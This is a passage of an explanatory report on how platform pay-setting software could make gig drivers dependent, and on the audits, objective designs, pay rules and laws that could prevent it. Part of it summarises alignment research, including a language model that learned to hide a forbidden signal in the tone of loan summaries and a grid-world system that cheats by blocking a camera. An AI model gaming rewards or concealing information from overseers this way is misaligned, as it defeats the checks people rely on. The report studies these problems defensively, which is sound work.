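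The hours a driver works elsewhere measure how exclusive she is to the platform, which is different from how dependent she is on it. A closer measure of dependence would set z(u) to her weekly outside option, which is what she could earn in a week without the platform. Researchers could estimate this by paying randomly chosen drivers to stay off the app for a week and recording what they earn elsewhere. If drivers under the present software earned $500 that week and drivers under the new software earned $420, the new software would have added $80 a week, or $960 over twelve weeks, to the average loss from leaving. This assumes that the platform was worth the same to both groups.

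### An audit that could settle it

A platform could test for emergent capture by running several versions of its bonus software on randomly chosen drivers. All versions would have the same range of offers and budget per driver, so none could keep drivers by spending more.

| Version | Horizon | Retention credit | Signals of work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One week | No | Available |
| B | One week | Yes | Available |
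| C | Three months | No | Available |
| D | Three months | No | Removed, along with the record of past bonuses |

The audit would have two phases:

1. For about four months, each version makes offers to its own drivers and learns from the results. It begins with a period of random offers, so that it does not settle on a bonus merely because it never tried anything else. Researchers follow the drivers' hours and earnings on other apps.
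2. For the next three months, every driver gets the same version of the software, which no longer learns. Differences in how it treats the groups must then come from what the first phase did to the drivers.

In the second phase, the platform can avoid cutting anyone's pay by recording the offer the software would have made and paying the ordinary rate. It can also give randomly chosen drivers a 10% raise for a week, similar to the temporary raises in Caldwell and Oehlsen's experiments. If version A's drivers worked 10% more that week and version C's drivers worked only 5% more, version C would have left its drivers less responsive to pay. A sample of drivers in each group would also take the paid week off.

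The case for emergent capture would be strong if version C's drivers worked less on other apps than version A's, earned less in their week off, responded less to the raise, and would have received lower offers for similar trips. The effect should also be weaker under version D. If version C's drivers worked less elsewhere but could earn just as much there, the longer horizon may only have led the software to treat them better. Equal results in all four groups would suggest the managers' rules or the platform's size as the cause. Comparing B with A would show whether a retention credit can replace a long horizon.

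Detecting a one-hour difference in time spent on other apps would take about 1,600 drivers in each group if those hours have a standard deviation of 10 hours, by the same calculation as for the streak bonus's $4 cost. The researchers would have to keep following drivers who quit, because a change in who stays, like the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news audiences, could be mistaken for capture.

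Drivers also affect one another. If version C drew enough people away from Lyft, version A's drivers would lose part of their outside option too, and the comparison would understate the damage. The platform could check for this by giving version C to one driver in ten in some cities and nine in ten in others, although it would need many cities.

No single organisation holds all the data.

| Data | Who holds it |
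|---|---|
| The software's targets, horizon, inputs and permitted offers | The platform |
| Every offer, and the chance that the software would make it | The platform |
| Pay, waiting time and accepted trips | The platform |
| Documents on why managers chose these settings | The platform, though a court or regulator may be able to demand them |
| Hours and earnings on other apps | The rival platforms, and drivers who request their records |
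| Earnings from ordinary jobs | Drivers and their employers |

The main obstacle is getting the platform to cooperate, since it would be paying for evidence that might be used against it. Drivers can assemble part of the record without the platform's help, as those in the Oxford audit did, but they cannot change the software's horizon or find out what it was. A cheaper start would be to look through old A/B tests. Large platforms run so many that some tests have probably changed a horizon or a retention target for a random group of drivers. Those drivers' records from other apps, if they agreed to share them, would show whether the change affected where they worked.

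## Which objectives would stop an optimiser from cultivating dependence?

In the driver example, the company loses $4 on the streak bonus in the first week and earns it back through later pay cuts. Software that didn't count the later gain would score the bonus as a loss and not offer it. But companies also make investments that are slow to pay off and benefit drivers, and a useful fix has to allow those.

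Suppose the platform can also give an independent driver a short course on airport pick-ups. The course costs $4 and raises the platform's weekly profit by $3 from the next week on, because she wastes less time between trips. She also earns more and keeps her account with the rival open. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, plain pay is worth $100 to the platform, the course $123 and the bonus $132. A good objective would make the software choose the course and reject the bonus.

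### Shorter horizons

An investment that costs C dollars this week and returns G dollars in every later week pays off when γ is above C/(C + G). The threshold is 0.5 for the bonus and 0.57 for the course, so any horizon short enough to rule out the bonus also rules out the course. But if the course returned $5 a week, its threshold would be 0.44, and a γ of 0.47 would allow the course and exclude the bonus. If a $1 bonus affected the driver as much as the $4 one, its threshold would be only 0.2. Shortening the horizon excludes the investments that take longest to pay back, and payback time has little to do with whether an investment harms anyone.

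Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain that a shorter horizon puts some kinds of influence out of reach and leaves others too little time to repay their cost. It can also hide a cost. Their example is clickbait, which wins a click today and loses the reader's trust later. (Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.)

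A short horizon can also hurt a driver who is already dependent. Suppose 10% of dependent drivers on low pay quit for good each week. At γ = 0.9, low pay is then worth about $74 to the optimiser and plain pay $100, so a patient optimiser would not cut her pay, but a myopic one still would.

### Approving plans in advance

A retention credit cancels the effect of a short horizon because it adds the value of later weeks to this week's score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in *MONA*, with tighter control over the credit. Their method trains a system on one step at a time and adds to the reward an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without using the step's results.

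A platform manager could credit the airport course with $27, the value of $3 a week starting next week at γ = 0.9. She could credit the bonus with nothing, because its only benefit is that drivers stop using the rival. The course would then score 33, plain pay 10 and the bonus 6. A model fitted to past profits would instead credit the bonus with $36, raising its score to 42.

One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows why the source of the credit matters. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning across both steps, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. In one example,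 it described the same finances more harshly when the researchers changed the applicant from Welsh to English. One-step training prevented this, but the hints came back when the researchers based the credit for each summary on the outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the task. A retention credit estimated from what drivers did after earlier bonuses has the same weakness.

The method rules out any good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. It also can't stop harm that is rewarded within a single step, such as a bonus that brings in $11 in its first week. A weak overseer may reduce performance further. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model in another of the original tests, a small grid world where a system can cheat by blocking a camera. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it did the task as intended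 only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the shorter training may explain much of the gap.

### Hiding the signs of dependence

Software that could not tell dependent drivers from independent ones would seldom gain by cutting pay. But deleting the data on drivers' other accounts is not enough to stop the software from telling them apart, because other records can serve as proxies.

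Suppose half the drivers are dependent, and 70% of them accept nearly every trip, compared with 30% of independent drivers. A driver who accepts nearly every trip then has a 70% chance of being dependent, and low pay would bring in $9.80 on average, slightly less than plain pay. Now suppose that regular hours are an equally good sign of dependence, and that the two signs are unrelated among drivers of the same kind. A driver who shows both has an 84% chance of being dependent, and low pay brings in $11.83 on average. Each record looks harmless to an engineer who checks it separately, because low pay brings in more than plain pay only when the two are combined.

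The software may not need any sign that a driver has become dependent. It could offer every new driver a bonus in her first week and low pay from then on, using only the date she joined. A company would therefore have to hide joining dates and past offers from the software too.

Hiding this much data has drawbacks. DiDi's hold control, for instance, would probably make worse matches without drivers' acceptance records. The company would also be unable to check whether drivers were becoming dependent, unless it kept the data for auditors and withheld it only from the software that makes offers.

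### Rotating the software between drivers

Krueger and colleagues move learners between copies of an environment, a method they call context swapping. It is meant for cases where an outer loop, such as a series of A/B tests, selects myopic software that happens to invest in the future. A platform could run ten versions of its software on ten groups of drivers and move each version to the next group every week. A version that offers the bonus earns $6 from a driver instead of $10, and the version that arrives next collects $14. The version that created the dependence falls behind the others, so the company drops it.

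The airport course fails for the same reason, since its $3 a week goes to the next version. Context swapping therefore prevents as much useful planning as a short horizon does. It also fails against a retention credit, because a version collects the credit for its bonus before it moves on. And it assumes the groups don't affect one another, which may be untrue within one city.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that swapping learners between environments failed on the simulated news site because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, and because the copies grow apart over time. When they ran the simulation themselves, swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first but led to more change in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

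### Leaving the outside option out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose an alternative that keeps the long horizon and excludes only the reward gained through one part of the world. They call that part "delicate" if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and deliberate influence could easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. A driver's outside option is also easy to harm, but it is easier to judge what would be good for it, since almost anyone would rather have a better one.

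The method starts with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the streak bonus, it has two main paths:

- offer → this week's trips and pay → profit
- offer → rival account → the pay she will accept later → profit

An optimiser can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its decision to its reward, so the second path gives it an incentive to close the rival account. To remove this incentive, the designers choose a default offer, such as plain pay, and score every offer as though the account had ended up as it would have under the default.

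Under plain pay the account stays open, so each later week is worth $10 whichever offer the driver gets now. At γ = 0.9 the bonus scores 6 + 90 = 96, against 100 for plain pay and 123 for the course. The bonus scores $4 less than plain pay at every discount factor, and the course keeps its full value. The default hardly matters here, because even if the default were the bonus, the software would treat the account as closed under either offer, and plain pay would score 136 against 132 for the bonus.

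The designers need to know how much of the later profit came through the rival account, which is hard to measure. Suppose driving every day also teaches the driver where the busy streets are. An experiment that gave the bonus to randomly chosen drivers might show later profit rising by $4 a week, but the designers couldn't tell how much of that came from the closed account and how much from experience. If more than about 44 cents of the $4 came from experience, the bonus would be worth offering even under this objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments generally can't identify such path-specific effects beyond a single step, so designers have to add assumptions or work in a simulator. Dean and colleagues want designers to write down how a system changes each person's state, but they find that researchers studying recommenders have mostly tried to predict and control such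 changes and have done less work on monitoring them.

Drivers can still become dependent even when the designers get all of this right. If experience adds $1 a week, the bonus scores 105 and there is a good reason for the software to offer it, but the account still lapses. Random trials have the same effect. If the software tries the bonus on 5% of independent drivers each week, and lapsed accounts never reopen, 46% of drivers will be dependent after twelve weeks.

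Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that removing an incentive is safe only if accidental influence does little harm. When they tested their method on the simulated news site, it slowed the change in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Readers' interests still changed, as they also did with random recommendations.

### Charging for lost outside earnings

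A penalty also covers accidental harm, because it applies whatever the reason for the offer. Let L be the amount by which an offer lowers the driver's weekly outside earnings, compared with plain pay, and let λ be the charge per dollar:

reward = profit − λ × L

Suppose the closed account lowers her outside earnings by $8 a week. If the charge applies in every later week, the bonus is worth 132 − 72λ at γ = 0.9 and stops beating plain pay once λ is above 0.44. If the charge covers only one week's loss, the bonus is worth 132 − 8λ and doesn't stop beating plain pay until λ is above 4.

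| Discount factor | λ needed if the charge applies every week | λ needed if it applies once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 49 |
| 0.998 | 0.50 | 249 |

The weekly charge is much more robust than a one-off charge. With λ at 0.5, it cancels the whole $4 that the platform gains from low pay, so this bonus can't be profitable at any horizon. A one-off charge that works at a discount factor of 0.9 would be far too small if an engineer later raised the factor to 0.99.

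Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a penalty of this kind to stop machines from causing damage that nobody could undo. Their reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / scale

where R is the ordinary reward, Qᵢ is the long-run value that the system could obtain if it pursued some other goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale keeps the penalty comparable across situations. In the driver version, her ability to earn elsewhere replaces the system's ability to pursue other goals. Because Q covers the long run, a single charge at the time of the offer can account for all the later weeks.

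Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds and found that five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. But when λ was above 1, the system never reached its intended goal.

Their penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, partly because a machine that gains abilities may become harder to correct. Penalising gains would be a mistake with drivers. If the airport course also raised what a driver could earn at Lyft by $8 a week, a λ of 0.5 would reduce its value from $123 to $87, and the software would stop offering it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative effects, which suits drivers better. Even this penalty could discourage a pay rise large enough that drivers stopped driving for Lyft.

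Penalties tested on other problems have had substantial drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues trained a simulated recommender to also satisfy users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, while the score by original tastes rose from about zero to 6.21. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents granted favours that could harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of risky favours that did harm only from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of requests the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. When the agents instead got automatic feedback on the errors their earlier changes had caused, they could go on granting favours and choose safer ways to do so.

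A platform would also have to estimate what a driver could earn elsewhere, and it would profit from a low estimate. If it estimated the $8 loss at $4, the bonus would be worth $114 at a λ of 0.5, still more than plain pay. Even honest estimates can err in the same direction. In one of Carroll and colleagues' comparisons, a learned model of the users gave the unpenalised recommender a combined score of 7.17, although the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

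### What to compare the driver with

The size of the penalty depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is what the driver could earn elsewhere on the day she joined. But if Lyft has raised its pay by $8 a week since then, the loss caused by the bonus only brings her outside earnings back to the baseline, and the platform incurs no penalty. If Lyft leaves the city, the platform incurs a penalty for a loss it didn't cause.

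Comparing her with a driver who had received plain pay all along corrects for changes at Lyft, but it also lets the platform offset one effect against another. If the course raises her outside earnings by $8 and the bonus lowers them by $8, the total effect is zero. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for saving a vase from disposal and then disposes of it anyway, which returns the world to the baseline.

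An objective can avoid encouraging offsetting by comparing, at every decision, the effects of taking the action with those of doing nothing from that point on. A bonus that follows the course then incurs the full penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested several penalties with this baseline and found that none of them encouraged offsetting. The comparison must still cover a long enough period. If the rival account lapses three weeks after the bonus, a comparison of next week's outside earnings will show no loss.

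Random offers would be a bad baseline, because a platform that picked one of the independent driver's original three offers at random each week would make 80% of drivers dependent within four weeks. Random recommendations may have been a reasonable baseline for Carroll and colleagues.

A company could also replace the charge with a strict limit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences, and found that each one either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious. The strictest requires a system's actions to be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences a person might come to have. In some of their examples, only inaction meets this requirement. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits that allow a system to influence people up to a point.

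A limit on drivers' lost outside earnings would have to apply to each driver. At γ = 0.9, the bonus costs a driver $72 in outside earnings, so the software could give it to more than a quarter of drivers and still keep the average loss below a $20 limit.

### Why higher earnings are a poor target

A company might try to protect drivers by adding their earnings to the target, so that the software maximises profit + μ × pay. Suppose plain pay comes to $100 a week. The driver gets $104 in the week of the bonus and $96 on low pay. The weekly scores are then:

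| Weight on pay (μ) | Plain pay | Streak bonus | Low pay, once she is dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 58 | 62 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 1.5 | 160 | 162 | 158 |

With μ at 0.5, the bonus loses 2 points in its first week, and low pay gains 2 points in every later week. Both figures are half what they were, so the bonus still raises the total score whenever γ is above 0.5. With μ at 1, all the offers score the same.

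With μ, the weight on pay, at 1.5, the software offers the bonus because it raises the driver's earnings, then returns her to plain pay. Her earnings rise for a week and never fall below their old level, but she loses her other account. If the company later reduces μ, the software can cut her pay at once. A report on driver earnings would show nothing wrong until then.

Rewarding the software for how much drivers gain by using the platform would be even worse. That gain is the difference between their pay and their outside option, so it grows by $8 a week when the outside option falls by $8. Estimates of this gain can help people decide whether the work benefits drivers, but using them as a target would reward the platform for making drivers' alternatives worse.

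The company could instead add outside earnings to the target, though few companies would do so voluntarily. This works like the penalty, except that it also rewards increases in those earnings. With a weight of 0.5, the software would pay $4 for a course that raised a driver's earnings at Lyft by $8 a week but was of no use to the platform, because the score would be 132 with the course and 100 without it.

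Fairness targets for creators can also fail to prevent dependence. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest making fairness one part of what a recommender optimises over time, which avoids sacrificing engagement at every step. But if the target covers only exposure on the platform, a creator could receive a fair share of that exposure for years while losing her following elsewhere.

### Drivers who are already dependent

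Most of these changes don't help a driver whose rival account has already closed. Cutting her pay doesn't lower her outside option further, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the path-specific objective still counts the full $4 gain. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent won't push a person into a river to clear the shortest route, but it will take that route if the person falls in by accident.

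They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and in many settings it is. On a platform, it means the software would still pay $4 less to any driver who had become dependent through a random trial, a manager's scheme or a rival's closure. Giving pay a weight above 1 would prevent the cut but also bring back the bonus. The more direct remedy is to rule out low offers with a pay floor or a published rate for everyone.

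## Which pay and contract rules remove the gain from dependence?

If the platform could not offer the driver low pay after a streak bonus, the bonus would lose the platform $4 whatever target the company gave its software. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that work well even when everyone acts in their own interest, has several ways to limit what a platform may offer. Many of these rules were written to solve other problems, and some do not reduce the gain from dependence.

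### Targets that rise after a good week

Weitzman's (1980) work on planned economies, *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the almost universal practice of using current performance to help set future targets. A factory that beats this year's target gets a harder one next year, so its manager has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and couriers with weekly targets would recognise it. It also occurs in private firms. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

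Suppose a courier earns $5 a delivery. Each delivery from the 41st to the 50th in a week costs her $4 in effort and petrol, and each one after that costs her $8. Without a bonus, she makes 50 deliveries. The platform gains $10 from each delivery after paying her, so it offers her a $35 bonus for reaching 55. In the second week, it can either keep the target at 55 or set it five above the number she made in the first. The table shows her gain over the two weeks, which is her total earnings minus her pay for 40 deliveries a week and the costs of the extra deliveries.

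| Second-week target | Deliveries in weeks 1 and 2 | Courier's gain | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus in either week | 50 and 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Stays at 55 | 55 and 55 | $60 | $1,030 |
| Five above week 1, and she does not look ahead | 55 and 60 | $45 | $1,080 |
| Five above week 1, and she looks ahead | 45 and 50 | $50 | $915 |

A courier who looks ahead gives up the first bonus and stops at 45. This costs her $25 in the first week, but it lowers the next target from 60 to 50, which is worth $30 to her. The platform would have done better with no bonus, and better still by promising not to change the target.

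If a courier does not look ahead, the platform earns most by raising her target. The same is true if the platform sets one target for a large group, as Wu and colleagues do in their plans for Meituan's couriers. If one courier in a group of 500 makes ten fewer deliveries to keep the next target low, the group's average falls by only 0.02 deliveries, so she may as well earn the bonus now. The other couriers reason the same way, and the target rises for all of them. A platform that uses group targets therefore has much less reason to promise not to raise them.

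### Promising to ignore a driver's record

Laffont and Tirole study a regulator that pays a firm in two periods without knowing how efficient the firm is. If the regulator can commit in advance, it does best to offer the same contract twice and ignore what it learns in the first period. If it cannot, no first-period contract will get firms at every level of efficiency to reveal how efficient they are, because a firm that passes itself off as slightly less efficient than it is loses almost nothing now and gets an easier contract later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, argue that planners in practice usually make no such commitment.

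A ride-hailing platform may not know how poor a driver's alternatives are. If accepting a bad offer leads to more bad offers, she has a reason to refuse some trips she would otherwise take. Those refusals cost the platform money too, so it might gain by promising that her acceptance record will not affect her pay.

The ratchet effect also depends on a worker's other job options. Laffont and Tirole assume that what the firm could earn elsewhere does not depend on its first-period results. They point out that in an earlier model, where other employers reward good results, workers try to prove their ability instead of hiding it. In an experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when employers did not compete for workers and almost none when they did, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. A driver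 who cannot take her ratings to another app is closer to the situation without competition.

The platform can make the streak bonus unprofitable for itself by guaranteeing plain pay for long enough after the bonus, even if it is free to cut pay later. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a guarantee of 21 weeks is enough. With a company's own factor of about 0.998, the guarantee would have to last nearly 60 years. For a patient company, a guarantee with an end date therefore works only if the driver's dependence wears off before the guarantee ends, for instance because she has had time to reopen her Lyft account.

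### Threshold bonuses and proportional bonuses

A company can also restructure a bonus so that it no longer pushes drivers towards a single app. Suppose Uber and Lyft both offer the same bonus to a driver who has time for forty trips a week. The table compares three designs, each paying $40 if she makes all forty trips for one company.

| Uber trips | Lyft trips | $40 for reaching 40 trips | $2.50 for each trip above 24 | $1 for every trip |
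|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 39 | 1 | $0 | $37.50 | $40 |
| 32 | 8 | $0 | $20 | $40 |
| 20 | 20 | $0 | $0 | $40 |

Only the proportional bonus, $1 for every trip, lets her divide her work as she likes. If B(x) is the bonus for x trips, a scheme penalises splitting whenever B(x + y) is more than B(x) + B(y). The middle design, a quota with a fixed payment for each unit above it, is a common incentive in planned economies. It removes the cliff at forty, so keeping a Lyft account active with one trip a week costs a driver only $2.50, but it still pays more to drivers who work for one company.

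The penalty for splitting work between apps can waste petrol and time. With both apps open, a driver can accept whichever passenger is nearer. If that saves her $15 a week in petrol and time, she will split her work under the proportional bonus. Under the threshold bonus, she will give up that saving and stick to one app to get the $40, and some passengers will wait longer.

Companies use threshold bonuses because they cost less than proportional ones. Suppose a driver makes 24 trips for Uber and 16 for Lyft, Lyft offers no bonus, and she would move her Lyft trips to Uber for $40. A proportional bonus would have to be $2.50 a trip, and Uber would also have to pay it on the 24 trips she already makes for Uber, for a total of $100. A threshold bonus would cost $40. A company is therefore unlikely to switch to proportional bonuses on its own. Proportional bonuses would remove one way of making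 drivers dependent, but they wouldn't stop a company from underpaying drivers who are already dependent.

### One rate for everyone or a separate offer for each driver

Suppose four drivers could each do a job worth $20 to the platform. Their alternatives are worth $6, $10, $14 and $18, and each will work for any pay that at least matches her alternative. If the platform must post a single rate, it earns most at $10, which two drivers accept. If it knows each driver's alternative, it can offer each driver exactly that amount.

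| Pay rule | Jobs done | Platform's gain | Drivers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, chosen by the platform ($10) | 2 | $20 | $4 | $24 |
| A separate offer for each driver | 4 | $32 | $0 | $32 |
| One rate of $18 | 4 | $8 | $24 | $32 |

With personalised offers, all four jobs get done and the platform keeps the whole gain. At the $10 rate, two customers go without a driver, although both jobs are worth more than the drivers' alternatives. A posted rate of $18 produces the same total gain as personalised offers and gives drivers three-quarters of it, but the platform would not choose that rate.

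Posting a rate also changes which drivers the platform gains from making dependent. If the driver with the $6 alternative could get only $2 elsewhere, a platform with personalised offers would pay her $4 less, but a platform with a posted rate would still pay her $10. If instead the driver with the $10 alternative could get only $6 elsewhere, the platform could lower the posted rate to $6, keep both drivers and earn $28 instead of $20. That gain of $8 is twice what it would get with personalised offers. In a large fleet, one driver's alternative hardly affects the most profitable rate, so the platform would have to weaken many drivers' alternatives at once.

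The streak bonus could do that if every driver got it. But as long as at least 29% of drivers can still leave, the platform makes less profit from low pay for everyone than from plain pay. The drivers who can leave therefore protect those who can't, which is a good reason for one rate to cover both new and established drivers. If the platform can lower a posted rate at any time, the rate gives drivers no other protection.

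### Fares that drivers have no reason to game

A platform can pay all drivers the same for the same trip and still vary pay by the trip's length, time and place. If pay varies by the right amount between trips, drivers accept whatever they are sent, and the platform has less need for penalties or bonuses to make them accept.

Garg and Nazerzadeh, one of whom worked at Uber, show how a surge, a temporary rise in pay when cars are scarce, can set these differences wrongly. Suppose drivers ordinarily earn $30 an hour, and a surge doubles that rate for any trip that starts in the next ten minutes. A ten-minute trip pays $10 and a forty-minute trip pays $40, although most of the longer trip happens after the surge ends. A driver who accepts the short trip and then works at the ordinary rate earns $27.50 in 45 minutes. If she refuses it and gets the long trip five minutes later, she earns $40 in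 the same time.

Now suppose the platform adds $12.50 to every trip instead of doubling the fare, which costs the same if half the trips are short. Accepting the short trip leads to $35 after 45 minutes, and waiting for the long one leads to $32.50, so she accepts. Uber made a change of this kind. (Doubling works better when a surge lasts for most of the day, because a short trip then doesn't use up the driver's only chance to earn the higher rate.)

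Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the idea on 503,383 trips made through RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing company in Texas, in early 2017. They compared each driver's earnings over the 90 minutes after accepting a trip with those of another driver who was free nearby. RideAustin multiplied its fares at busy times, when drivers would often have earned more by refusing short trips. When the researchers recalculated pay with a fixed addition instead of a multiplier, short trips during high surges became worth about $15 an hour more. This simulation used past trips, so it assumes drivers would have behaved the same way under the new rule.

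The rule does not protect drivers from low overall pay. In an appendix, Garg and Nazerzadeh explain that the platform can scale every payment down by the same proportion without changing which trips are worth accepting. If drivers earn $30 an hour and could get $25 elsewhere, the platform can cut all payments by a sixth. If their alternative then falls to $20, it can cut the original payments by a third instead, keeping the whole gain from drivers' worse alternatives.

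*Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) describes a system that sets fares across a whole city and several hours. Its prices are the same for all drivers and don't depend on anyone's history, and it works without penalties or long contracts. Drivers in the same place at the same time can expect the same future earnings.

Suppose two drivers are outside a stadium at 9:50, each with time for one trip. One passenger would pay up to $20 to leave now. At 10:00 the match ends, and two more passengers would pay up to $50 and $30. These amounts are on top of a basic payment that covers the driver's costs. At 9:50 there are two cars and one passenger, so a system that balances only current supply and demand lets the fare above the basic payment fall to zero and sends one car off with the $20 passenger. That leaves one car at 10:00, which goes to the $50 passenger.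 The two rides are worth $70 in total, and the driver sent off at 9:50 would have done better to refuse.

Ma and colleagues' method keeps both drivers until 10:00 and provides rides worth $80. Any fare from $20 to $30 would support this plan, and the method sets the fare at $20, the lowest. The researchers were surprised to find that accepting every dispatch is always in a driver's interest only if the method uses the fares that are worst for drivers.

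Drivers' alternatives still affect their pay. If each driver could earn $25 elsewhere that evening, the fare would have to be at least $25, so losing that alternative would cost each driver $5. In the basic version, drivers receive everything passengers pay, so passengers gain the $5 and the platform doesn't. Ma and colleagues assume that the platform knows all demand in advance and that drivers have the same costs. They also leave out competition between platforms, so the model cannot show whether a company would gain by drawing drivers away from a rival.

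### Capping or voting on the commission

A commission cap directly limits the platform's share of the fare. Fisher predicts that drivers' hourly earnings would rise by 14% if Uber's 2017 commission fell by 15 percentage points. The table gives the details behind this prediction. Its figures are approximate, and the last column follows from Fisher's elasticities.

| | Before the cap | With the cap |
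|---|---|---|
| Fare for an hour of travel | $44 | $65 |
| Driver's share | 66% | 81% |
| Time with a passenger | 51% | 32% |
| Driver's hourly earnings | $14.70 | $16.70 |

Fares rise by almost half, because the platform now earns less from each ride and has less reason to keep them low. (Fisher's text says that time with a passenger falls by two-thirds, but a fall that large would leave drivers worse off than before.)

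A commission cap stops the platform from using its power over drivers to take a higher commission. But the platform could still gain if drivers' poor alternatives put more cars on the road at the same pay, because shorter waits attract passengers.

The cap's effect depends largely on whether it applies to every trip or only to the average. Fisher models one average fare and one average commission. If a law capped only the average commission at 19%, a platform with equal numbers of dependent and independent drivers could take 30% from the dependent ones and 8% from the others. The streak bonus might then remain profitable. A cap on every trip would prevent this, but it would also stop the platform from taking more on some trips to subsidise others.

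Fisher also considers drivers choosing the commission together, through an organisation that sets the rate to maximise their hourly earnings, knowing that the platform will then choose the fare. Whether drivers choose well depends on how easily passengers can go elsewhere. The table applies Fisher's formulas to two invented markets. In the first, a 1% rise in fares reduces demand by 5%, and a 1% rise in the share of time drivers are busy, which makes passengers wait longer, reduces it by 3%. In the second, passengers are ten times as sensitive to both. Drivers' elasticity is 4 in both markets.

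| Passengers | Commission the platform chooses | Commission drivers choose | Best commission overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly loyal | 52% | 20% | 25% |
| Very ready to leave | 52% | 38% | 39% |

The best commission overall is the one that gives passengers, drivers and the platform the largest combined gain. When passengers are loyal, drivers choose a commission below that level, because the platform responds by raising fares and most passengers pay them. When passengers would readily leave, drivers gain little from a lower commission, so they choose one close to the best. Fisher proves that the drivers' choice equals the best commission when competition for passengers is perfect, and concludes from Uber's figures that the American market was close to that. Regulators could then ask drivers what the commission should be without worrying about strategic answers.

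This result needs more than competition for passengers. Fisher's model assumes that elasticities stay the same after a large change in fares, and it has no periods in which a platform could invest in making drivers dependent. It also treats drivers as a single group, although those who work long hours and those who drive twice a month may want different things. (A minimum rate for time with passengers, like Seattle's, does worse than a cap in the model.)

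### Rules that a platform's software learns

A company can use software to search for a rule instead of choosing one by hand. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) simulates a marketplace where two sellers use Q-learning to set prices, as in the experiments where such sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. The platform's software sets a price limit, which can depend on the prices the sellers have just quoted, and hides any seller whose price is above it.

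In each round of training, the sellers adapt to the platform's current rule for 50,000 steps, while the platform's software receives no reward. Over the next 30 steps, the software's reward is the consumer surplus that the sellers' new prices produce. By the end of training, both sellers were visible and charged the lowest available price that covered their costs, which brought consumer surplus close to its maximum. Software that received a reward at every step, including while the sellers were still adapting, could not beat the best hand-written rule.

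A fixed price limit failed when the sellers' costs rose from 1 to 1.38. Neither seller could make a profit below the limit, and consumer surplus fell to zero. Limits that varied with the sellers' prices worked much better, if training had included random prices. The experiment covered only two sellers with five possible prices each, because larger versions would have needed too much computing power.

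Brero and colleagues assume a benevolent platform that tries to give shoppers as much value as possible. Sellers' profits do not count towards the reward, and the learned rule leaves sellers with the smallest profit per sale that the available prices allow. The training method would work just as well with a different reward, such as commission. Training would then search for the rule that brought in the most commission after sellers had adapted. If the simulated sellers also had their own websites, one candidate rule would be to hide any seller who charged less there.

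## Which laws would keep leaving cheap, and have they worked?

The EU's Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022, applies to very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and Amazon's marketplace was among the first. Under Article 5(3), a gatekeeper can't stop sellers from charging different prices elsewhere, and the act's preamble extends the ban to indirect penalties such as a higher commission or removal from the site. Amazon would therefore probably break the law if it hid every seller who charged less on their own site. Losing the Buy Box is a similar penalty, though it isn't listed in the preamble.

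Without such a penalty, the seller in the earlier example could charge $24 on her own site instead of $30 and earn $45 more a week. More importantly, sales on her site would rise from five a week to 20, giving her more to rely on if she leaves the marketplace. But the ban does not limit the marketplace's general fees. A fee increase of 50 cents an item on her 100 weekly sales there would cost her $50, more than the $45 she gained.

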